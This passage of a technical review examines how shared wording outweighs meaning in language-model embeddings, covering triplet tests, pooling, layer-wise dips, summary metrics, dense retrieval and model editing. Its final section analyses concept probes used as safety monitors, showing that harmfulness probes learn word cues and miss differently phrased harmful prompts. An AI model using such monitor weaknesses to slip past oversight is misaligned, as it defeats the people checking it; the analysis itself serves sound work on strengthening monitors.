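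Swaps are by far the hardest edits. The anchor "A child holds a spoon and looks at a cupcake" and its distractor "A child looks at a spoon and holds a cupcake" contain exactly the same words, so their hidden states can differ only because of word order. With 245 triplets, a model that performs at chance would usually score between about 27% and 39%. Four of the nine models score below this range on object swaps, so in those models shared wording outweighs shared meaning. The other five are at chance or somewhat above it.

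Larger models do better on some edits but not reliably on swaps. E5-Mistral-7b-instruct, which has about 65 times as many parameters as BERT base, scores highest on replaced attributes (87%) but only 33% on swapped objects. Sentence-T5-xl, which is about a sixth the size of E5-Mistral-7b-instruct, scores highest on both kinds of swap.

The mix of edits strongly affects any overall score. E5-Mistral averages 67% if the five edit types count equally and 79% if all triplets count equally, because replacing an object is both the most common edit and the easiest.

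Developers usually make embedding models by contrastive training, which pulls the embeddings of matching texts together and pushes those of other texts apart. Rizwan and colleagues suggest that this training favours the easiest signal that separates texts, which is often a difference in the things the texts mention. If the training examples seldom include two texts that differ only in who does what to whom, training does little to make the model encode that difference strongly. This explanation is plausible, but neither study varied the training data to test it. Comparing KaLM with Gemma 3 wouldn't isolate the effect of contrastive training either, because the two models also differ in their attention.

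### Pooling and instruction tuning

Mean pooling generally gave higher success rates than using the last token's state in the pretrained and instruction-tuned models. The advantage was clear on CounterFact and usually smaller on SugarCrepe++.

Using the last token has two disadvantages on CounterFact. First, the anchor and distractor in the example both end in "originally from", so their last states start from the same embedding, while the paraphrase ends in "to". Second, the anchor and distractor would both be followed by a place name, and *LLM-based Embeddings* explains that pretraining moves the state at each position towards the output vector of the next word. The anchor and distractor can therefore have similar last states even though they are about different people.

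Mean pooling is also biased, toward texts that begin with the same words. Under causal attention, two such texts have identical hidden states at every layer up to the first word that differs. The pizza-box anchor and distractor share the first six of their nine words. Suppose each word is one token, and all the states have equal length and are perpendicular unless identical. The two averages then have a cosine of 6/9, or about 0.67, from the shared beginning alone. The paraphrase starts with a different word, so this effect doesn't raise its similarity to the anchor.

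In the CounterFact example, the paraphrase benefits instead, because it shares the beginning "Justin Fleming was" with the anchor. This probably explains part of the difference between the two test sets, although many triplets don't follow these patterns. Shared beginnings can't be the only cause of failures, because BERT-style embedding models still do poorly on swaps even though they use attention in both directions, which lets one changed word affect every state.

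Base and instruction-tuned models had nearly the same success rates in the first half of the network, but the rates of the instruction-tuned models rose faster in later layers. Rizwan and colleagues conclude that tuning mainly adapts the later layers and leaves much of the lexical influence from pretraining in place, since the tuned models still failed on many SugarCrepe++ triplets near the top.

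To check whether the wording of the prompt affects the result, they also ran the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 12B on CounterFact with three different instructions before the text and once with none. With mean pooling, the curves across layers had almost the same shape, with an average distance correlation of 0.993 (1 is the maximum). With the last token, the average correlation was 0.78, and the curves differed mainly in the second half of the network. Comparisons of last-token embeddings should therefore keep the prompt fixed.

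### The dip in the middle layers

With mean pooling, the success rate often falls in the middle layers, at about 40% to 60% of the depth, and recovers later. The token-identity probes also do worst at this depth. With last-token embeddings, the success rate usually levels off or improves slowly in the middle layers.

Wording causes the most errors in the layers where the probe is worst at recovering words. Both can happen in the same layer because the probe only tests whether a linear map can turn a state back into the token's original embedding. Cosine similarity depends on anything two texts have in common, including the identical states of a shared beginning, whether or not a probe can decode them. This doesn't explain why errors increase in those layers, since the two texts' states for a shared beginning are identical at every layer.

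Meaning is also harder to use in these middle layers. Rizwan and colleagues evaluated each layer on tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), a standard set of embedding tests. Scores for classification, retrieval and sentence similarity rose at first, fell or stagnated in the middle layers, then rose again. Reranking scores, which measure how well a model orders a list of documents, stayed nearly constant. Clustering scores were noisy but generally improved with depth. Most models did best in the last few layers, though not always in the last one.

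A test on single words gave a similar curve. Rizwan and colleagues trained linear probes to identify the dictionary sense of a word in context, using the 1,000 most frequent senses in an annotated corpus. In Gemma 3 12B, accuracy fell in the middle layers and only partly recovered in the later ones.

### Prompt entropy

Rizwan and colleagues compare the dip with prompt entropy, a measure of how evenly the hidden states of one text spread over different directions. If the rows of $Z$ are the states of its $T$ tokens at some layer, the calculation starts from

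$$\tilde K = \frac{ZZ^\top}{\text{tr}(ZZ^\top)}, \qquad H = -\sum_{i=1}^{T} \mu_i \log \mu_i,$$

where $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_T$ are the eigenvalues of $\tilde K$ and add up to 1. If all the states point in the same direction, one eigenvalue is 1 and the entropy is zero. If they are perpendicular and equally long, all eigenvalues are $1/T$ and the entropy has its highest value, $\log T$.

Entropy also depends on the lengths of the states. Two perpendicular states of length 1 have an entropy of 1 bit. If one of them becomes ten times as long, the eigenvalues are 0.99 and 0.01 and the entropy falls to 0.08 bits, although their directions haven't changed and they are just as easy to tell apart.

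This happens in real models. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that the state of the first token, usually a special marker that begins every input, becomes 1,000 to 10,000 times larger in the same layers where entropy drops. They proved that if this state's squared length is $c$ times the sum of the other states' squared lengths, the largest eigenvalue is at least $c/(c+1)$. To test whether this growth causes the drop in entropy, they removed the first feed-forward layer's contribution to that token in Llama 3 8B. Entropy then stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02.

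Low prompt entropy can come from one very long vector, even if the model has not compressed the content of the text. The same vector could also affect the triplet test if the average includes the first token. Suppose the first token's state has length 1,000 and is the same for every text, and every word adds a component of length 1 in another shared direction. The averages for the nine-word anchor and the nine-word distractor then both point in the direction (1, 0.009), while the average for the eleven-word paraphrase points in the direction (1, 0.011). The paraphrase is farther from the anchor than the distractor is, only because it has more words. Leaving the first token out of the average would remove this effect of word count.

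This may partly explain the dip, but it can't explain all the results. The token-identity probes read individual states without averaging, and they show a dip too. Rizwan and colleagues also found a dip in the model with full attention, whose entropy stays roughly constant across layers.

### Are the middle layers the best or the worst?

Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the middle layers. They evaluated every layer of several models, including Pythia, Llama 3 and BERT, on 32 MTEB tasks. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer outperformed the last layer, by 2% to 16% on average, and the best layer was often around the middle. They argue that the middle layers compress the input by discarding noise while keeping the information that tasks need.

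The two groups may disagree less than they seem to. Both found that the last layer often isn't the best. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues repeated the 32 tasks on larger models and located the peak between 25% and 75% of the depth. A curve with a dip at 50% and a maximum at 70% would fit both that range and Rizwan and colleagues' description. The choice of model also matters. Skean and colleagues did much of their detailed analysis on Pythia 410M. Li and Subramani found no dip in the readability of words in the larger Pythia 6.9B, but they did find one in newer models.

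The evidence that compression improves embeddings is weaker than the evidence for the scores themselves. Skean and colleagues found that entropy and task performance are related across the layers of Pythia 410M, but this doesn't show that one causes the other. They also compared Llama 3 with two embedding models derived from it. Both derived models were less sensitive to small changes in the input, such as swapped characters, but one had higher prompt entropy than Llama 3 and the other had lower.

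Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, measured intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions needed to describe a set of states locally. They used the last token's states for 50,000 sequences of 20 words from each of three text collections. In four of the five models, a peak in intrinsic dimension began around layer 6 or 7 of 32 and had mostly ended by layer 20. In the fifth, OPT, the peak lasted from about layer 17 to layer 23. The peak disappeared when the words were shuffled.

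A high-dimensional phase and low prompt entropy can occur together because intrinsic dimension measures variation among the last states of many texts, whereas prompt entropy measures variation among the tokens within one text. The last states can differ in many ways across texts even when the first token dominates each text.

Cheng and colleagues' probing results partly match Rizwan and colleagues'. The probes became worse at telling which words a sentence contains during the high-dimensional phase and tended to recover afterwards. But the probes for grammar and for whether a sentence makes sense reached or nearly reached their best accuracy in the same phase and mostly maintained it. Cheng and colleagues also found no later dip in accuracy at classifying film reviews or toxic comments. Meaning was therefore easy to read in layers where Rizwan and colleagues found it weak.

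One reason could be that a trained probe can ignore directions that reflect wording, while a distance depends on every direction. A probe can then decode meaning easily even if wording has more effect than meaning on the distances in the triplet test. This can't explain the MTEB classification scores, which dip even though they also come from trained classifiers. Pooling may be the more relevant difference there, since Cheng and colleagues used the last token and Rizwan and colleagues used the mean.

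Two other studies found that hidden states reflect shared meaning. In DeepSeek-V3, Acevedo and colleagues found that the similarity between paraphrases is low in early layers and high in the central ones, while randomly paired sentences have a similarity of zero in every layer. This is evidence against a general loss of meaning in the central layers. But the comparison did not include distractors, sentences that share wording but not meaning, and these could be even more similar than the paraphrases.

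*Representation Interventions Enable Lifelong Knowledge Memory Control in LLMs* (2025) does include distractors. It measures the overlap between questions with Rouge-L, a score from 0 to 1 based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. The distractors averaged 0.61 and the paraphrases 0.51, yet the paraphrases' hidden states were closer to the original's. The gap is much larger in the pizza-box triplet, where the distractor scores 0.89 and the paraphrase 0.60. Shared meaning may outweigh shared wording only when the difference in overlap is small.

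### Experiments that could settle it

All these measurements would have to come from the same models, layers and texts. The easiest first step is to repeat the triplet test without the first token in the average. If the dip disappears, it came from the pooling method, and the middle layers may be as good as Skean and colleagues found. If it remains, the other tokens must be responsible.

The next step would be to remove the very long state inside the model, as Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues did, and then run both MTEB and the triplet test. They measured how the removal affected entropy and attention, but not embeddings. If compression helps, scores in the middle layers should fall. Because removing any component could damage the model, a similar intervention that leaves entropy unchanged should serve as a control.

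A third experiment would show whether the middle layers lack the distinction between paraphrases and distractors or whether shared wording only hides it. A researcher could train a linear map on some triplets to bring paraphrases closer than distractors, then test it on triplets with different words and different changes in meaning. If the map does as well in the middle layers as in later ones, the distinction is there and ordinary cosine similarity gives it too little weight. If it does clearly worse, the distinction is harder to extract from the middle layers, which would contradict the simplest interpretation of Cheng and colleagues' results.

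Comparing more curves across layers won't settle the question. Neighbouring layers have similar states, so most measures change smoothly with depth, and any two that reverse direction near the middle will correlate. A model with 40 layers therefore doesn't provide 40 independent observations. Rizwan and colleagues also acknowledge that their probes don't establish a mechanism.

### What a failed triplet can mean

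A distractor differs from its anchor by only a few words, so it is usually close in meaning too. People near a table with closed pizza boxes are in almost the same situation as people near a table with open ones. A high cosine between the two captions is therefore reasonable, and the error is only that the cosine between the anchor and its paraphrase is lower. A low success rate on such items shows that wording outweighs small differences in meaning, but not that it would outweigh large ones, such as the difference between a caption about pizza boxes and an unrelated text with many of the same words.

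A model may also fail the triplet test because it represents "open" and "closed" alike. The anchor and distractor then have nearly identical hidden states, so even a small effect of wording on the paraphrase will cause a failure. The test can't distinguish this insensitivity to the changed word from a strong influence of wording.

Paraphrases also cause problems because they can change the style as well as the words. "Individuals are positioned close to" is stiffer than "People standing near", while the distractor keeps the anchor's style. Some paraphrases also shift the meaning slightly. SugarCrepe++ paraphrases "A motorcycle is parked inside of a building" as "The building contains the parked motorcycle", which suggests that the reader already knows about the building and the motorcycle. An embedding that reflects this difference will get a lower score.

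### Building a sound test set

Adding a fourth text to each item separates insensitivity from the influence of wording. It combines the paraphrase's wording with the distractor's meaning:

| | Original wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| Open boxes | the anchor | the paraphrase |
| Closed boxes | the distractor | the new text: "Individuals are positioned close to a table with closed pizza boxes" |

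Suppose the anchor has a cosine of 0.82 with the paraphrase, 0.91 with the distractor and 0.78 with the new text. The paraphrase and the new text differ only in meaning, which lowers the cosine by 0.04. The distractor and the new text differ only in wording, which lowers it by 0.13. Meaning therefore affects the cosine, but wording has about three times the effect. If the new text also had a cosine of 0.82, the model would be insensitive to the change in meaning. Ait Hou and Hwa's comparison of word forms and meanings applies the same logic to single words.

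A language model can write most of the texts if something else checks them. *CROP* (2026) uses a similar procedure for mathematics problems. One pass writes a paraphrase and a version that changes a single stated condition, a separate pass checks both, and only triplets that pass strict validation are used for training. For a test set, people should make the final check. They can pick the odd one out of three texts without knowing which is which, and the set should keep only items on which they agree. They also need to be able to decide from the text alone. Dumpala and colleagues left out captions with an added object or attribute because some of these can be recognized as wrong only by looking at the image.

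The paraphrase and distractor should be about as long as the anchor, and the changed word should come early in some items and late in others. If a causal model fails much more often when the change comes late, the cause is probably the identical hidden states before the changed word. Each kind of edit should be scored separately, and about 400 items per kind are enough to estimate a success rate to within 5 percentage points. If several items share an anchor, the confidence interval should come from resampling anchors.

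A useful first step, before running any model, is to score the items with plain word counts. If the set opposes wording to meaning, word counts should fail on almost every item, and any item they pass, like the one about Justin Fleming, belongs in a separate group. The embedding should use the layer, pooling method and prompt of the intended application, since a result for mean pooling in layer 16 is weak evidence about a search engine that uses the last token of the final layer.

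## Effects on summary scoring, retrieval and model editing

In the triplet test, shared words often outweigh a small difference in meaning. The same effect can cause software that compares hidden states to give a bad summary a good score, rank the wrong passage first in a search, or apply a correction to the wrong fact. The harm depends on the application, and in retrieval a preference for shared words is often useful.

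### How BERTScore and BARTScore work

Older summary metrics such as ROUGE and BLEU count the words and phrases that a summary shares with a reference text. They therefore give low scores to a good summary in different words. BERTScore avoids this by comparing hidden states instead of strings. Let $v_1, \dots, v_T$ be the hidden states of the reference's tokens and $\hat v_1, \dots, \hat v_{\hat T}$ those of the candidate's. BERTScore finds the closest match in the other text for every token and averages the cosines:

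$$R = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i} \max_j \cos(v_i, \hat v_j), \qquad P = \frac{1}{\hat T}\sum_{j} \max_i \cos(v_i, \hat v_j), \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Suppose the reference is "police arrested protesters". If each word in "officers detained demonstrators" has a cosine of 0.7 with its counterpart, the score is 0.7. If each word in "protesters arrested police" has a cosine of 0.9 with the same word in the reference, the score is 0.9, although the sentence reverses the meaning. Word order affects the score only by changing the hidden states.

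BARTScore uses probabilities instead of cosines. BART is a model that takes one text as input and generates another, and BARTScore is the average log-probability it assigns to the summary's tokens given the comparison text.

### Summaries with the right words and the wrong meaning

Rizwan and colleagues tested BERTScore and BARTScore on 500 news articles with short human-written summaries. For each article, they had GPT-5.2-mini write a distractor that reuses the article's distinctive words and names but is about something else. BERTScore gave the distractor a score at least as high as the human summary's in 64% of cases, and BARTScore did so in 20%. The average BERTScore was 0.691 for the distractors and 0.649 for the human summaries. The average BARTScores were −3.92 and −2.95, so BART assigned a typical token of the human summary about 2.6 times the probability of a typical distractor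 token.

The error rate in ordinary use is probably not 64%, because evaluators usually compare a candidate with a human-written reference summary. Here the human summaries averaged 0.649. They would have scored exactly 1 if compared with themselves, so they were compared with another text, most likely the article. This favours the distractors, because their words come from the article, while a human summary often paraphrases it.

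Some distractors may also convey part of the article, which would justify part of their score. GPT-5.2-mini was prompted to try to use all the article's words while hiding its topic, and to check the result itself. A human check would show how many distractors still convey some of the article's content.

### Whether newer evaluators have the same weakness

*BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a shift from metrics such as BERTScore to LLM judges, which are language models instructed to assess a text. Judges handle differences in wording and format better but need much more computation, so the earlier metrics are still useful.

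*Pass or Fail?* (2026) compared the two approaches on answers to Greek school examinations. A completely wrong mathematics answer got 0.70 from BERTScore and 0 from the judge. Average BERTScores were nearly the same for all models, between 64% and 71%. On one set of exams, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 66% by BERTScore and 31% by the judge. On the other, Gemma 4 26B scored 69% by BERTScore and 83% by the judge. A BERTScore of 0.65 is therefore weak evidence of quality by itself.

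LLM judges have a different bias related to wording. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind to the Human Touch*, had nine models with 1 to 12 billion parameters choose between a human-written and a machine-written summary of the same article. They presented each pair in both orders and counted a preference only if it stayed the same. In all but one model, the preference for machine-written summaries grew as the two summaries shared fewer words. Part of this trend is unsurprising, because judges have little basis for choosing between nearly identical summaries and more often chose by position in those cases.

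Fang and colleagues didn't test their LLM judges on summaries designed to cause errors, so their results don't show whether the judges would fail on the distractors that BERTScore failed on. The judges were also small compared with current models. The 64% failure rate applies to one way of using BERTScore, so it isn't evidence that an LLM judge would fail at a similar rate.

A user can test any scorer by writing two versions of each of about 200 reference summaries, one a faithful paraphrase and the other keeping the words but changing who did what. The scorer should compare both versions with the same text it would use in the real evaluation. The failure rate is the share of pairs in which the false version scores at least as high as the paraphrase, and 200 pairs give an estimate accurate to within about 7 percentage points. Running ROUGE on the same pairs shows how much better the scorer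 does than simple word matching.

### Literal matching in dense retrieval

A dense retriever is an embedding model used for search. It turns the query and every passage into vectors, then ranks the passages by the cosine or dot product of their vectors with the query's. BM25, the traditional alternative, scores a passage by adding up a weight for each query word it contains, with higher weights for rarer words. Dense retrievers should find relevant passages that use different words from the query, but they can still rank passages higher for repeating the query's wording.

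Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, used 250 factual questions to test whether retrievers score a passage higher when it uses the same form of a name as the query. For "When was Seyhun born?", one passage begins with "Seyhun" and the other with "Houshang Seyhoun", but both give the same date of birth. When the query used the short form, the passage with the same form scored higher on average. The paired t-statistic, which is the average difference in score divided by its standard error, was 14.4 for the retriever Contriever-MSMARCO and 16.6 for Dragon+. Dividing by $\sqrt{250}$ gives average differences of about 0.9 and 1.05 standard deviations of the score difference.

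This preference can be reasonable. A different spelling could refer to a different person, so an exact match is some evidence that a passage is relevant. The preference becomes a problem if it counts for more than whether the passage contains an answer.

Fayyaz and colleagues therefore built a harder test with two competing passages. One repeats the name from the question twice and adds a sentence about it that doesn't contain the answer. The other contains the answer, with four unrelated sentences before it and four after it. Eight retrievers chose the passage with the answer between 0.4% and 8.0% of the time. ReasonIR-8B scored highest at 8.0%, and Contriever-MSMARCO scored 0.8%.

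These failures can't be attributed to literal matching alone, because the wrong passage is also shorter and mentions the name earlier and more often. The correct passage is mostly about something else, so a single vector for it should mostly reflect the unrelated text. Still, a high score is poor evidence that a passage contains the answer. In a related test, every retriever gave the higher score to a similar passage with a false answer. Fayyaz and colleagues report that GPT-4o models did worse with this passage than with no passage, a drop of 34%.

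### Newer retrievers and other causes of error

*Your Prompt Should Do More* (2026) added a paraphrase of the query to the texts that an embedding model had to search. The score of Qwen3-Embedding-4B fell from 0.994 to 0.529 for finding a translation, and from 0.112 to 0.038 for finding the answer to a question. The model is failing to distinguish a text similar to the query from the kind of text that the instruction specifies. This is a different problem from favoring similar wording over similar meaning, because a paraphrase has the same meaning as the query.

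*Retrieved but not ranked* (2026) tested searches for mathematics problems that require the same technique as the query. When the wording was heavily disguised, the right problem never came first but appeared further down the list. This is closer to a pure effect of wording, because whether a result was correct depended only on the shared technique.

Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026), in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, found an error that shared words can't explain. They compared passages that differed only in the answer they named. Retrievers gave higher scores to the passage with the answer that the underlying language model already considered likely, even though the query didn't contain that answer. The more the model favoured the answer, the larger the difference in score tended to be, with correlations of 0.21 to 0.52 across eight retrievers. The correlations remained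 positive, at 0.13 to 0.30, when the passage with the expected answer stated a different relation from the one in the query.

More capable retrieval models may depend less on words shared between the query and the text, but the evidence is thin. *What the Query Remembers* (2026), a study of searches for classical Arabic poetry, found that the success of such models depended less on this overlap. The finding is based on nine models and held for only one of the study's two datasets.

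### When exact matching is better

Someone who searches for an error code, a gene or a function name usually wants that exact string. *Do Static Embeddings Add Value to Hybrid Dutch Retrieval?* (2026) points out that BM25 does well on identifiers, names and rare words, and that dense retrievers may give these too little weight.

Two queries from *Embeddings vs. Grep* (2026), a study of code search, show the trade-off between BM25 and dense retrieval. For "simplify_regexp doesn't replace trailing groups", which contains a rare function name, BM25 scored 1.00 on a ranking scale from 0 to 1, and the dense retriever scored 0.33. For "Skipped DB cache deletion when culling offset is zero", which consists of more common words, BM25 scored 0.00 and the dense retriever scored 1.00. No dense retriever kept a statistically significant lead over BM25 after the researchers adjusted the length of the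 text segments that BM25 searched.

*Benchmarking Literature Retrieval for a Model Organism* (2026) reached a similar result with 1,656 queries about a species of amoeba. The score was the average of one divided by the rank of the first correct result, counting only the top ten. BM25 scored 0.593 alone and 0.568 combined with a dense retriever. Using a large language model to reorder BM25's results raised the score to 0.707, so judging meaning better could still improve the ranking.

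Dense retrievers can outperform exact-matching methods such as BM25 even when passages resemble each other. In *RARE* (2026), they did so in every subject area. OpenAI's large embedding model led BM25 by 28 percentage points on Wikipedia text, but by only 12 on legal and 8 on financial documents, where many passages share the same wording.

### Checking a retriever and changing the query

Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Masking or Mitigating?*, measured how closely retrieval scores follow word overlap. If $A$ is the set of distinct words in the query and $B$ the set in the passage, the overlap is

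$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

Across six retrievers, the average size of the rank correlation between this overlap and the score was 0.43. Part of this correlation may reflect a preference for short passages. If a passage contains all five words of a query, $J$ is 0.5 for a passage with 10 distinct words and 0.05 for one with 100. The share of query words that occur in the passage, $|A \cap B| / |A|$, doesn't fall when a passage contains additional words.

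Computing the correlation separately for passages that answer the query and passages that don't keeps it from being positive simply because relevant passages tend to share words with the query. A more direct test uses two passages of equal length per query, one that answers it in different words and one that repeats its words without answering it. The error rate is the share of queries for which the second passage ranks higher. Comparing the retriever with BM25 on real queries shows whether exact matching would help or hurt.

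Goyal and colleagues also tested whether rewriting the query reduces bias. When a language model rephrased each query, the average t-statistic for four biases, including literal matching, fell from 8.7 to 4.0, but the correlation with word overlap rose by 7%. They conclude that rephrasing mainly made the scores noisier, which lowers a t-statistic without removing the preference. Adding a model-written passage to the original query instead reduced the correlation by 36%, although it increased the average bias of one retriever.

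### What a weight edit changes

Model editing corrects a fact in a language model without retraining the model. A successful edit also works for paraphrases of the original prompt (generalization) and leaves answers to other questions unchanged (locality).

Many editing methods treat a weight matrix $W$ in a feed-forward network as a memory. The network turns the hidden state at the subject of a sentence into a vector $k_1$, the key, and $Wk_1$ carries the stored fact. To store a new value $v_1$, the simplest edit described by Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit*, is

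$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_1 - Wk_1)\,k_1^\top}{k_1^\top k_1}.$$

Multiplying by $k_1$ shows that $\hat W k_1 = v_1$, as intended. For any other key $k$, the output changes by

$$(\hat W - W)k = (v_1 - Wk_1)\,\frac{k_1^\top k}{k_1^\top k_1}.$$

The edit leaves the output unchanged for a key perpendicular to $k_1$. For a key with $k_1^\top k = 0.5\,k_1^\top k_1$, the output changes half as much as it does for $k_1$. If similar wording gives two prompts similar keys, an edit to one also affects the other.

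AlphaEdit reduces such side effects by collecting keys for knowledge that should stay the same and restricting the update to directions perpendicular to all of them. If $P$ is the projection onto these directions, the update has the form $\Delta P$, and $\Delta P k_0 = 0$ for every collected key $k_0$. The update therefore preserves the outputs for the collected keys and their linear combinations, but it can change the outputs for other keys.

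### Prompts that resemble an edit

Rizwan and colleagues made 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B with AlphaEdit and examined the answers to prompts about other subjects. For example, if an edit changes the answer to "The twin city of Pittsburgh is", it should not change the answer to the similarly worded "The twin city of Portsmouth is" or to a reworded version such as "Portsmouth has a sister municipality named".

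They compared the next-token probabilities before and after the edits, $p$ and $q$, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\text{JSD}(p,q) = \tfrac12\,\text{KL}(p\,\Vert\,m) + \tfrac12\,\text{KL}(q\,\Vert\,m), \qquad m = \tfrac12(p+q).$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. JSD is zero if the distributions are identical and at most 0.69 with natural logarithms. The calculation used only the 20 most probable tokens before the edits and the 20 most probable after them.

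| Measure | Worded like the edit | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.290 | 0.242 |
| Share of probability that moved | 56.1% | 49.3% |
| Most probable next token changed | 56.6% | 49.3% |
| Answer from an edit in the top 20 | 2.3% | 2.1% |
| Answer from an edit in the top 50 | 8.5% | 4.3% |

Predictions changed more on prompts worded like the edit than on reworded prompts, on every measure. For the reworded prompts, though, the divergence was still 83% as large, and the most probable token changed 87% as often. Similar wording therefore accounts for only a small part of the damage in this comparison.

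The table also shows that the edits mostly changed the model's answers to something other than the answers they had introduced. The most probable token changed for over half of the similarly worded prompts, but an answer from an edit of the same kind of fact appeared in the top 20 for only 2.3%.

The reworded prompts still asked for the same kind of fact, so similar meaning could have caused some of their changes. A third group of prompts about unrelated facts would help separate the effect of similar meaning from general damage. Repeating the measurement after a single edit would also help, because after 2,000 edits a prompt may resemble many of them.

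Suresh and Hariharan's results support the idea of general damage. After 2,000 AlphaEdit edits, Llama 3 8B's locality score on the CounterFact test set fell from 89.5% to 69.0%, and its generated text was often incoherent. Suresh and Hariharan couldn't determine whether the edits or a software fault caused this. Qwen2.5 3B's locality score fell only from 84.0% to 80.0%, although 99.8% of its edits succeeded. The size of the wording effect may therefore also differ between models.

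A user can check an edit by recording the model's answers to all three groups of prompts before and after it. The groups should contain only questions the original model answers correctly, since even a small disturbance can change an uncertain answer. The change in the unrelated group measures general damage, and the difference between the similarly worded and reworded groups measures the effect of wording.

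### Separating paraphrases from look-alikes

Some editing methods leave the model's weights unchanged and store each correction in a separate table, called a codebook, under a key that is the hidden state of the edited prompt. If a new prompt's hidden state is close enough to a key, the system returns the stored answer. Shared wording can bring two prompts' hidden states so close that one prompt triggers a correction meant for a different subject.

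Rizwan, Rosati and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Lexical Bias in Model Editing*, addressed this with a method called PENME. A small two-layer network transforms the hidden states before the comparison. If $d$ is the distance between an edited prompt and another prompt after this transformation, the training loss is

$$\mathcal L = \begin{cases} \tfrac12 d^2 & \text{for a paraphrase,} \\ \tfrac12 \max(0,\, m-d)^2 & \text{for a look-alike or an unrelated edit.} \end{cases}$$

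The first case pulls paraphrases towards the edited prompt, and the second pushes other prompts away until they are at least a distance $m$ from it. The cutoff for each edit is then set to the distance between the edited prompt and its farthest training paraphrase, plus a small margin.

They trained the network on 1,000 CounterFact examples and tested it on 500 others. The first two columns show how often a look-alike was closer to the edited prompt than a paraphrase was. The last two, from a separate test with 2,000 edits, show how often look-alikes kept their original answer and how often paraphrases received the new one.

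| Model | Look-alike closer, before | Look-alike closer, after | Look-alikes unchanged | Paraphrases corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-small | 46% | 6.4% | 78.7% | 80.8% |
| GPT2-XL | 10% | 2.8% | 84.7% | 87.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 11% | 0% | 86.9% | 90.6% |

GRACE, an earlier codebook method, left 99.7% of look-alikes unchanged in Llama 2 7B but corrected only 0.2% of paraphrases, because its cutoff was very small. PENME balanced leaving look-alikes unchanged and correcting paraphrases much better.

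In Llama 2 7B, no look-alike in the first test was closer to its edit than the paraphrase was, yet 13% of look-alikes triggered a wrong answer in the second test. The first test compares a look-alike only with its own edit, while a working codebook compares it with all 2,000 edits. The look-alike may fall within the cutoff of another edit, especially one whose paraphrases are widely spread.

The network also works less well on new kinds of prompts. When the researchers trained it on 2,000 other CounterFact edits and then left it unchanged, it corrected 81.8% of paraphrases in that dataset. On zsRE, which has questions in a different style, the share of paraphrases corrected fell from 96.6% to 79.2%, and the share of unrelated prompts that kept their answer fell from 98.7% to 71.6%. Users should therefore test the codebook with prompts from the intended application, comparing each prompt with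 every stored edit. Measuring both error rates at several margins shows how many more wrong corrections would come with a higher success rate on paraphrases.

PENME doesn't fix the side effects of AlphaEdit, because it changes only the comparison with the codebook and not the keys inside the model. A transformation like PENME's could help a retriever or a summary metric, since both also compare vectors outside the model. It would need training examples from the task it is used for, including texts that share words but differ in meaning.

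## Checking concept probes for word cues

Concept probes use a model's hidden states to detect a property such as truth, harm or the need for a calculator. They are attractive as safety monitors because they need only a few hundred labelled examples and very little computation. But training can make a probe depend on anything that predicts the label. If the harmful training examples contain "bomb" and "hack" and the harmless ones don't, the probe can score well by detecting those words.

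The plain-sum view of the residual stream shows how directly this can happen. Suppose a linear probe with weights $w$ reads the mean-pooled hidden state $\bar h$ of a text with $T$ tokens. If $t_i$ is the token at position $i$ and $u_i$ is the sum of all layer updates there, then

$$w\cdot\bar h = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} w\cdot E[t_i] + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} w\cdot u_i.$$

The first sum is the bag of words that mean pooling always includes, with a fixed score for each vocabulary token, so this part of the probe is a word-count classifier. The second sum can reflect context, but training doesn't force the probe to use it. A probe on the last token's state can learn the same shortcut, because attention can carry information about earlier words into that state.

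In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate harmful questions from ordinary instructions. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same collections, but they recognized only 0.4% to 43% of AdvBench, a different collection of harmful prompts. Probes on the first layer reached 94% to 98% accuracy on prompts from the original collections, although a state after one layer can reflect little of a sentence's meaning. When the researchers asked three of the models whether AdvBench prompts were harmful, the models were right at least 99% of the time, so the probes had learned something other than harmfulness.

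A probe may detect particular words, such as "bomb", instead of the concept, or it may detect general phrasing and format, such as short questions rather than commands. A check for one can miss the other, and several of the best-known results concern only phrasing.

### A baseline without hidden states

The simplest check is to train a second classifier on the text alone, with the same labels and split. This classifier usually takes word counts weighted by TF-IDF, which gives rare words more influence. Many studies compare the two classifiers by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. A classifier that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5.

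In Wang and colleagues' data, classifiers that counted single words and word pairs reached accuracies of 0.84 to 1.00, mostly above 0.95. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports AUCs of 0.90 to 0.98 for text-only classifiers on toxic comments and jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training), and lower AUCs on sentiment, where "not bad" is positive even though "bad" is negative. When text alone is enough to classify the data this well, a probe's high score is no evidence that it detects the concept. The score doesn't prove that the probe relies on words either, since two classifiers can reach the same score in different ways.

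The comparison becomes informative when the words suggest the wrong answer. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict what a user's request requires: outside information ("source"), a calculation or comparison ("transformation"), or an action that changes something, such as a booking ("world effect"). They then tested the probes on 220 deliberately misleading requests. In one, a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 cables, and the user asks how many it lists. The title suggests a live inventory, but the answer is in the request. Each request targets one of the three properties, and the table gives the accuracy on that property.

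| Method | Source | Transformation | World effect | All 220 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word and word-pair counts | 61.0% | 44.3% | 79.5% | 61.8% |
| Word and character sequences | 64.9% | 44.3% | 76.7% | 62.3% |
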